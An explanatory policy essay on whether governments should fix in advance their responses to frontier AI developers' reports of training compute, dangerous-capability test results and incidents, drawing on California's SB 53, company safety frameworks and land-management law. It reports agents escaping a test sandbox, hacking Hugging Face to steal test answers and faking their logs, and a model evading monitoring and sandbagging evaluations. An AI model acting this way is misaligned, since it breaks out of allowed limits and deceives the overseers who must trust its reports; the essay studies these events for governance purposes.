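# Tying government responses in advance to reported frontier AI thresholds

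## What developers report and what could follow from it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models increasingly have to tell governments how much computation went into a model, how it did in tests of dangerous skills, and whether something has gone seriously wrong. The laws that require these reports mostly leave open what a government does after receiving one. A *tied response* is a government act, such as an inspection or a halt to a release, that a law or a public commitment specifies in advance and that officials must carry out once a reported fact crosses a stated threshold. Several bills include tied responses, but most enacted laws do not.

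### Frontier models and who builds them

The models at issue are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks, from writing software to analysing scientific results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. By late 2026, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra, several generations after o3.

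Because the set of frontier models keeps changing, a rule about them needs a test for which models count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a research group's public database, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a fixed threshold instead. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in an archive of AI laws.

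Few companies can pay for training on that scale, so few have anything to report. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers. It estimates that together they probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the hardware exists for more companies to reach that scale.

Three kinds of fact about frontier AI models can readily be compared with a threshold: training compute, capability evaluation results, and incidents. A *disclosed value* is any such fact that a developer must report.

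### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication or addition. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing 10^15 operations (a million billion) every second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach it. A hundred thousand such machines, sharing the work with no loss, would take a little under twelve days.

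A developer can calculate this total before training begins, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers. The count under SB 53 also includes any training the developer adds later. If the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later refinement took another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The count excludes the computing power a model uses to answer questions, and that omission matters more than it once did. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in what they can do.

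Lawmakers have used compute mainly to set a *scope threshold*, a line that decides which developers or models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. A law can use compute this way without requiring developers to report the figure. SB 53 specifies what developers must include in the report they publish with each new frontier model, and training compute is not on the list. Outsiders often have to guess. When Epoch AI tried to list the models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate, so its researchers inferred the compute from the models' scores on standard tests. Before a government could tie a response to training compute, it would have to require developers to report the number.

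### Capability evaluations and safety frameworks

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a specific, often dangerous, task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several for hacking. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

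Even a result this clear yields more than one number. Mythos Preview would have met a threshold of "completes the attack at least once" but not one of "completes the attack in most attempts". The difficulty of the tasks can also affect whether a model meets a threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so an official who looked only at that tier would have seen no change.

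High scores are also better evidence that a model has a capability than low scores are that it lacks one. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

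A developer's response to a result depends first on its *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. SB 53 requires one from frontier developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The framework must describe the thresholds used to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

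OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened its testing environments, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes its own actions in pursuit of a goal.

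All of these steps were the company's own, and the announcement mentions government agencies only as partners with whom OpenAI would test the model. This kind of promise, that certain protections will be in place if a model has a certain capability, is called an *if-then commitment*, and it binds at most the developer. The same test result could also have triggered a government response, but no one had decided in advance what that response would be.

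### From the developer's desk to the official's

An *incident report*, unlike an evaluation result, concerns something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the statute reserves for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

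Suppose that on March 1 a developer's engineers discover an incident of the deceptive kind. The company has 15 days to report it, until March 16. If the engineers saw an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The company files its report through an online portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The form must have room for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

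An official at Cal OES now has the report and must review it. The statute sets no deadline for the review and does not require any decision to follow from it. The office "may" pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it, since the statute exempts such reports from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The statute requires nothing further of the office, although it specifies when developers must report and what they must include.

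The drafters stopped there because the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper lists how to sort and prioritise incident information among the choices the state faces in putting the law into effect. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

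Their article is about a case from the summer of 2026 in which the process did not start. During an internal hacking evaluation, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased OpenAI model escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. A senior Cal OES official said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

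Based on what was public in July, Arnold and Llerena thought that only the deceptive kind of incident could apply, and they doubted that the hack met every part of the definition. Outsiders could not then tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Knowing this earlier would not have settled whether the hack met the definition, because the question of increased catastrophic risk would have remained. But the finding came from an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow, and it came after the official had testified. Some of the facts that determine whether a developer must report an incident may emerge only through the kind of investigation that a report should prompt.

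California did act on the hack, though no provision fixed in advance required it to. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had opened an investigation and, in November, sued OpenAI. Two days after that story, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) put forward recommendations for wider incident reporting and for a new state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials would still decide whether to use that power.

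### Whether to fix the response beforehand

A government can decide how it will respond to a report before the report arrives, or it can leave officials *discretion*. With a response tied in advance, the report of March 16 might oblige Cal OES to commission an outside test of the model within thirty days, or to bar its wider use until the developer had shown that the fault was gone. With discretion, officials can choose whether and how to act, as they can under SB 53. A law can also fall between the two, for instance by requiring officials to decide by a certain date but leaving the decision itself to them.

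The choice is pressing in December 2026 because models can now go from failing a test to passing it every time within months, less time than most legislatures need to write a law. In April, the best result on AISI's weakly defended network was 3 completions in 10 attempts. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the test had taken five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

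## The parts of a tied response and how strongly it can bind

A complete tied response could require the national regulator to suspend a model's release within 30 days if an outside laboratory confirms that the model scores above 60% on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons. The suspension would last until the developer shows that its safeguards block that help. This hypothetical provision has seven parts: a value to measure (the score), a line (60%), someone who verifies the value (the laboratory), an act (the suspension), a body that must act (the regulator), a deadline (30 days) and a condition that ends the response (working safeguards).

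Little is known about how such provisions fail in AI law, but American land agencies have made similar commitments for years. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examines six cases in which agencies set out in advance what they would do if monitoring of wildlife, forests or rangeland showed a particular change. Several of the disputes it describes arose because a plan left one of the parts vague or assigned it to the wrong people.

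### How each part can fail

On the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, protective measures depended partly on the size of the mule deer population. Critics objected that the plan counted the local herd together with a larger one. If the local herd made up a fifth of the combined total and lost half its animals, the count would fall by only a tenth. An average score over many AI tests can hide a jump in one dangerous skill in the same way. A law can also omit a danger altogether. Company safety frameworks have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026).

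The value must also exist before the government is due to act. Bommasani and colleagues point out that test results, unlike training compute, come only once a model is finished, and that the model's effects on the public emerge later still. A government therefore cannot use a finished model's score to stop the training run that produced the model.

A threshold that no one can measure is hardly better than none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a score of 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Only one threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, had a numerical definition. That definition was fairly precise, but Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure the threshold.

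Even a numerical threshold needs a provision for unclear results. In 2025, some developers said they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a result triggers nothing under a law that applies when "the model has the capability", but it triggers the full response under a law that applies "unless the developer shows that the model lacks the capability".

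Developers usually run the tests themselves, so a law that accepts their results without checking them gives them a reason to find low scores. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, raise the same worry about companies' own estimates of risk. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, warn that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide it doesn't, leaving the law with little effect. At Pinedale, gas companies helped develop the monitoring plans and write the contracts for the monitoring, and some groups suspected them of trying to influence the science.

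Official verification can also fail for lack of funding. In its 2006 grazing rules, the federal Bureau of Land Management proposed to bar itself from correcting a rancher's practices until monitoring data showed a need for change. The bureau lacked the money and staff for even minimal monitoring, so the requirement would in effect have shielded ranchers from correction.

The act itself has to be specific. One of the bureau's land use plans stated that off-road vehicle use "will be monitored and closed if warranted". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was not a binding commitment courts could enforce, because a broad promise to monitor is not a discrete act. Schultz and Nie found that plaintiffs do better when monitoring is a precondition for something the agency wants to do. For example, environmental groups won a case against the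 bureau because it had approved grazing leases without first doing the monitoring its plan required. A legislature could do the same for AI by barring government departments from buying a model until the regulator had reviewed its test results.

Naming a body to act achieves little if it lacks the power or staff to do so. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments need to settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses a threshold. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs legal powers over the cloud provider. In a pilot exercise, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against various imagined crises. In the vast majority of cases,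 they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and call the results illustrative.

If a duty to review has no deadline, as at Cal OES, officials can meet it by continuing to review. A deadline is also of little use if the period it sets begins too late. Some critics at Pinedale feared that monitoring would detect harm to the deer and other big game only once it was beyond repair.

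The last part of a tied response, the condition for ending it, is easy to forget. Without one, a suspension can outlast the fault that prompted it, or officials can drop it under pressure while the fault remains. Land agencies sometimes use "green-light" triggers, which mark the conditions under which development may go ahead. The choice of condition also matters. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* reports that Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If a government used the same condition to lift a restriction, the least careful developer could end the restriction for everyone else.

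### Who the law covers and who has to act

A *response threshold* is a line that, when crossed, calls for a specified act by a government, whereas a scope threshold only determines whom or what a law covers. The two are easy to confuse because both can be numbers that a developer reports. US banking, for example, has a scope threshold of $250 billion in assets, and banks that reach it come under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A bank that grows past that size has done nothing wrong, and the Federal Reserve does not have to close it or restrict its lending.

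Training compute is better suited to deciding which models a law covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a stand-in for risk because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute as an initial filter for which models deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for further measures, including a pause. A law can therefore use compute to determine who must test and report, and the test results to determine what happens next.

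A tied response may also need a third threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project, recommends a significant gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause the work. For the 60% test, developers might have to report any score above 30%, to give officials some warning before they had to suspend a release.

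Crossing a threshold can also create duties for the developer but not the government. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model passes the compute threshold must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Google DeepMind has promised to "share information with appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That promise does not require the authorities to act on the information.

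A provision places a duty on whoever would break the law if a model crossed the threshold and no one acted. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but an office can read the report and do nothing more without breaking it.

### Six degrees of binding

A law can leave officials complete freedom in how they respond to a report, no freedom, or something in between. A hypothetical case shows the range. A developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's scope threshold, so the law covers it. On day 1 the developer reports that the model has passed a bioweapons-assistance test, meaning that it gave novices enough help to complete most of the steps. The developer's staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it on day 60.

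The possible response would bar release and all internal use except safety work until an outside laboratory confirms that the safeguards block the dangerous help. The laboratory would need until day 75 to confirm this. The table shows what happens if the agency in charge does the least that the law allows.

| What the law provides | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report only | The agency files the report | Nothing happens | The public has had the model since day 60, with no outside check |
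| 2. The report unlocks a power | The agency gains the power to impose the restriction | The agency has not used it | The public has had the model since day 60; the agency could still step in |
| 3. Officials must review and decide by a date | A 30-day clock starts | The agency issues a decision to take no action | The public has had the model since day 60, and the decision is on record |
| 4. A default applies unless officials override it with reasons | A 30-day clock starts | The restriction begins, because the agency has published no reasons against it | The public has had the model since day 75, with confirmed safeguards |
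| 5. Officials must take a named act | A 30-day clock starts | The agency orders the restriction | The public has had the model since day 75, with confirmed safeguards |
| 6. A restriction takes effect with no official act | The restriction begins when the developer files | The restriction continues | The public has had the model since day 75, with confirmed safeguards |

A law that gives an agency a new power once a threshold is reported leads to the same outcome as a reporting requirement alone if the agency is passive. But it lets an agency that wants to act do so at once, instead of asking the legislature for authority.

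An *automatic review obligation* is a duty to review and decide. The government must give an answer, although it can lawfully decide to take no action. The benefit is a dated decision that legislators, journalists and perhaps a court can examine.

With a default, the model is held back unless the agency acts to allow its release. Officials still have the final say through an *override*, a power to set the response aside in a particular case. Under the invented law, a regulator who favoured the release could publish reasons for it on day 29. How much the default binds therefore depends on how good the reasons have to be and who can challenge them.

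The table ranks responses from those that leave officials the most freedom to those that leave the least, which is not quite the same as ranking them from least to most reliable. If the agency misses its deadlines, the default restriction still begins on day 30, since it needs nothing from the agency. A restriction that depends on a mandatory order does not, so someone would have to go to court, and the company could release the model on day 60 while the case was pending. A court could at least identify what the agency had failed to do, because ordering a restriction by day 30 is a discrete act of the kind missing from the plan in *Norton*.

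Errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer's staff made a scoring mistake, and a second test on day 10 shows that the model failed. An automatic restriction has already kept the company from using the model internally for ten days. Officials with an override can set the default aside before it begins. Officials who must take a named act may have to impose a restriction they know is mistaken, if the law refers to the reported score and doesn't allow for corrections. A law that gives officials less freedom therefore depends more on a sound test and a trustworthy verifier.

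### Rules and standards

A legislature also has to decide how much of the response to spell out beforehand. In legal terms, a duty to act when a model scores above 60% on a named test is a *rule*, and a duty to act when a model poses an "unreasonable risk" is a *standard*. The economic comparison of the two goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) developed it further.

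Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency sets much of a standard's content afterwards. For example, a rule might list the chemicals that no one may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous" chemicals and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether a particular chemical was hazardous.

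A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to study all the chemicals first. It then takes less work to apply, because companies and courts need only consult the list. Suppose officials need 24 months of work to write a rule and one month to apply it to each case, while a standard takes four months to write and six months to apply. After four cases, each has taken 28 months of work, and from the fifth case on the rule takes less in total. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

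Rules are better for activities that happen often, and standards are better for behaviour so varied that any particular scenario is rare. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the disposal of dry-cleaning and car fluids as an example of a frequent activity. Many small businesses have to do it, and few could work out the environmental effects for themselves. A detailed rule for a substance that hardly anyone uses may never apply.

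Serious AI incidents are more like the rare substance. According to a Cal OES official, even the Hugging Face hack fell outside the four kinds of incident that SB 53 defines. Lawmakers who wrote a fixed response for every possible incident would spend much of their effort on events that never occur and would still miss some that do. On Kaplow's analysis, a standard therefore suits incidents better, with officials working out the response once they know what has happened.

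Test results are different, because developers can run the same test on every new model. Even if only two models crossed the threshold in ten years, every developer planning a model would need to know what would happen if its own did. Kaplow similarly argues that an activity can be frequent even if few cases reach a court, since a clear rule may lead many people to comply without dispute.

Kaplow's argument applies less directly to some tied responses, because it is mainly about how people behave when they expect a court to judge them later. With licences and injunctions, an official decides before the conduct in question takes place, and Kaplow notes that the difference between rules and standards may then disappear. Suspending a model's release is a decision of this type. Deciding once for a whole class of models still avoids considering the same question for each one.

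Whether a law uses a rule or a standard is separate from how tightly it binds officials. A law can set an exact threshold without requiring action, as when a regulator "may" suspend a model above 60%. It can also require action under a standard, but a regulator that "must" suspend any model posing an unreasonable risk can often avoid doing so by finding the risk reasonable.

A single scheme can also combine rules with a standard, as British nuclear regulation does. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain treats the risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which typically means until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI law could likewise set a fixed restriction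 for models that clearly pass a test for dangerous capabilities, and require officials to review unclear results and unforeseen incidents by a set date.

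## If-then commitments by companies and by governments

AI companies have published conditional promises about dangerous capabilities since late 2023, and some of their models have since reached the thresholds those promises set. The most detailed explanation of how such promises should work is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea the year before. Under these commitments, a developer delays a model's release or further development if the protections that a capability requires are not ready. A company can adopt the rule voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it.

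### The weapons-advice example

Karnofsky works through one case at length. A future model might be able to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make them. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a *tripwire capability*. In this case it is the ability to advise a malicious novice, step by step, until the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes the novice as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

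A developer whose model had this capability could deploy it only in ways that reliably prevented a determined user from getting the advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it could not meet both conditions, it should not deploy or keep the model.

Both protections are needed because someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Both are also hard to achieve. When Karnofsky wrote, users could "jailbreak" the leading models by phrasing requests to get around the refusal, and no one knew how to stop this without making a model refuse nearly everything.

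It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with the model and some basic equipment could build and release a real weapon. No one can run that experiment. Researchers could instead give participants equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 relied on quick tests, such as biology questions, which are far easier than making a weapon. A model that fails these tests is probably below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it has crossed it.

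Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that protections become due when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. For example, a developer might have to install them once its model answered biology questions as well as a specialist, even if no novice had yet made anything with its help. Some models that trigger the protections will turn out to be harmless. A company that sets its own buffer bears much of the burden of these false alarms itself, but a government that wrote one into law would have to justify restricting a product that no one had shown to be dangerous.

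### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire

Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates:

- advising a novice on a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, dramatically more cost-effective
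- greatly strengthening the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research itself

He selected threats with a real possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. Protections against them also had to be difficult to install, since a developer can add easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. These criteria exclude large-scale fraud, for example. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences before the losses grew too large. A response fixed in advance is more valuable where the first serious case could be a catastrophe.

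Karnofsky also suggested pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passed, no remaining practical test could offer reassurance, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act, even though passing would not prove that the model could cause a catastrophe outside the laboratory. A limit eval would also suit a legislature, which needs an identifiable event to write into a statute.

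### From promise to regulation

In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which companies, governments and civil society groups would spend the next one to two years publishing voluntary commitments and finding out which tests and protections were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next. Regulation based on the commitments that had worked could follow, perhaps as early as around autumn 2026.

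He thought regulation would eventually be necessary, because voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Until then, commitments could contain an "escape clause" that released a company if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. He thought it was probably too early for lawmakers to require companies to follow specific commitments, but lawmakers could encourage companies to write their own and ask about them in hearings and letters.

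Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Both companies stood to gain from a delay in binding rules. But his main reason for waiting was that the tests were immature, and readers can check this against what happened when companies began to apply their own thresholds.

### Proposals and pledges for governments

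*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, *Science*, May 2024) called for government policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed. The researchers also wanted companies to publish if-then commitments to cover the period before regulation was ready.

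Under this proposal, a legislature would debate the requirements in advance and would not have to pass a new law when a model reached a milestone. This is closer to a government response tied to a threshold than Karnofsky's example, in which the developer has to act and a regulator at most enforces that duty. But the *Science* paper is a short statement of policy goals, and it does not specify the milestones, the tests or the body that would decide whether a model had reached a milestone.

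Relaxing the rules when progress in the field slows down makes sense for rules about models that developers have yet to build, such as a requirement for approval before a large training run. It makes less sense for the security around a dangerous model that already exists, because a model that can help make a weapon keeps that ability.

At an AI summit in Seoul the same month, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable protections. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. In their statement, which Karnofsky quotes, they recognised that a model could pose such a risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The ministers did not commit their governments to do anything in particular once a model crossed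 a threshold.

The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

Sixteen companies had made a parallel pledge in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if no protections could keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies made more progress than the governments, since many of them published safety frameworks. When models began to reach dangerous capabilities, the developers were therefore applying thresholds they had written themselves.

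### What happened when models reached the thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 requires strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic built programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous content.

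Anthropic had not established that any model could help a novice make a weapon. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

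Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The commitment worked within the company, because Anthropic installed the protections without waiting for proof. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. A company can accept the drawbacks of its own caution, but an official who imposes the same protections on every developer needs evidence that will withstand a challenge.

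OpenAI's framework has two levels of concern, "High" and "Critical". In June 2025 the company said its models were approaching the High level in biology and described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7 it could not rule out the Critical level for a later model, Astra.

OpenAI resolved that doubt in less than four weeks, when *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model met the Critical threshold. In assessments led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to build an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a particular file. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI then tested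 it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the test, Astra found and used two more that no one had reported.

A demonstrated attack on a browser is much firmer evidence than Anthropic had in biology. The attack either works or fails, and a second team can repeat it within days. No comparable demonstration exists for weapons advice, because the decisive experiment would be a crime.

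OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the rating. A Critical rating required stronger safeguards, even for use inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but it did not prohibit release. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted the large run it had paused on August 28.

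For the public release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another system monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and stops work that looks unauthorised.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded that monitoring when testers instructed it to, and that it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI mostly saw these behaviors when it pushed the model toward them, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security restrictions.

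On September 28, AISI, an outside tester, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. The two organisations ran different tests, so both findings may be correct. But OpenAI alone had decided that the protections were good enough, and the model had already been on sale for more than three weeks when AISI reported its results.

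The consequences of a Critical rating had also changed since 2024. In the version of the framework that Karnofsky described, OpenAI scored a model's risk after taking protections into account. It could release the model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. In 2026, Astra kept its Critical rating, and OpenAI released it on the judgement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules allow a company to release a dangerous model if its protections are strong enough, but OpenAI could replace one rule with the other on its own authority. If a legislature tied a response to a developer's rating without defining that rating in the law, the developer could change when the law applied by revising its framework.

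### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards to match those of less careful competitors only if it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government for regulation.

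Version 3 drops the commitment to pause. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of protections it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish its own plans in a roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". It will also publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its protections against them, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

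Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Politics had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to achieve the protections needed at higher levels. For the third reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

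GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly protections or even a pause. The heavier the response a law ties to such a declaration, the less it can rely on developers to make one.

Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy would bind it, and that breaking its word has made future cooperation harder, between companies and with governments. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom the post quotes, thinks the new policy is better, but writes that many employees had presented the old commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to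 be, and that this showed poor judgement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

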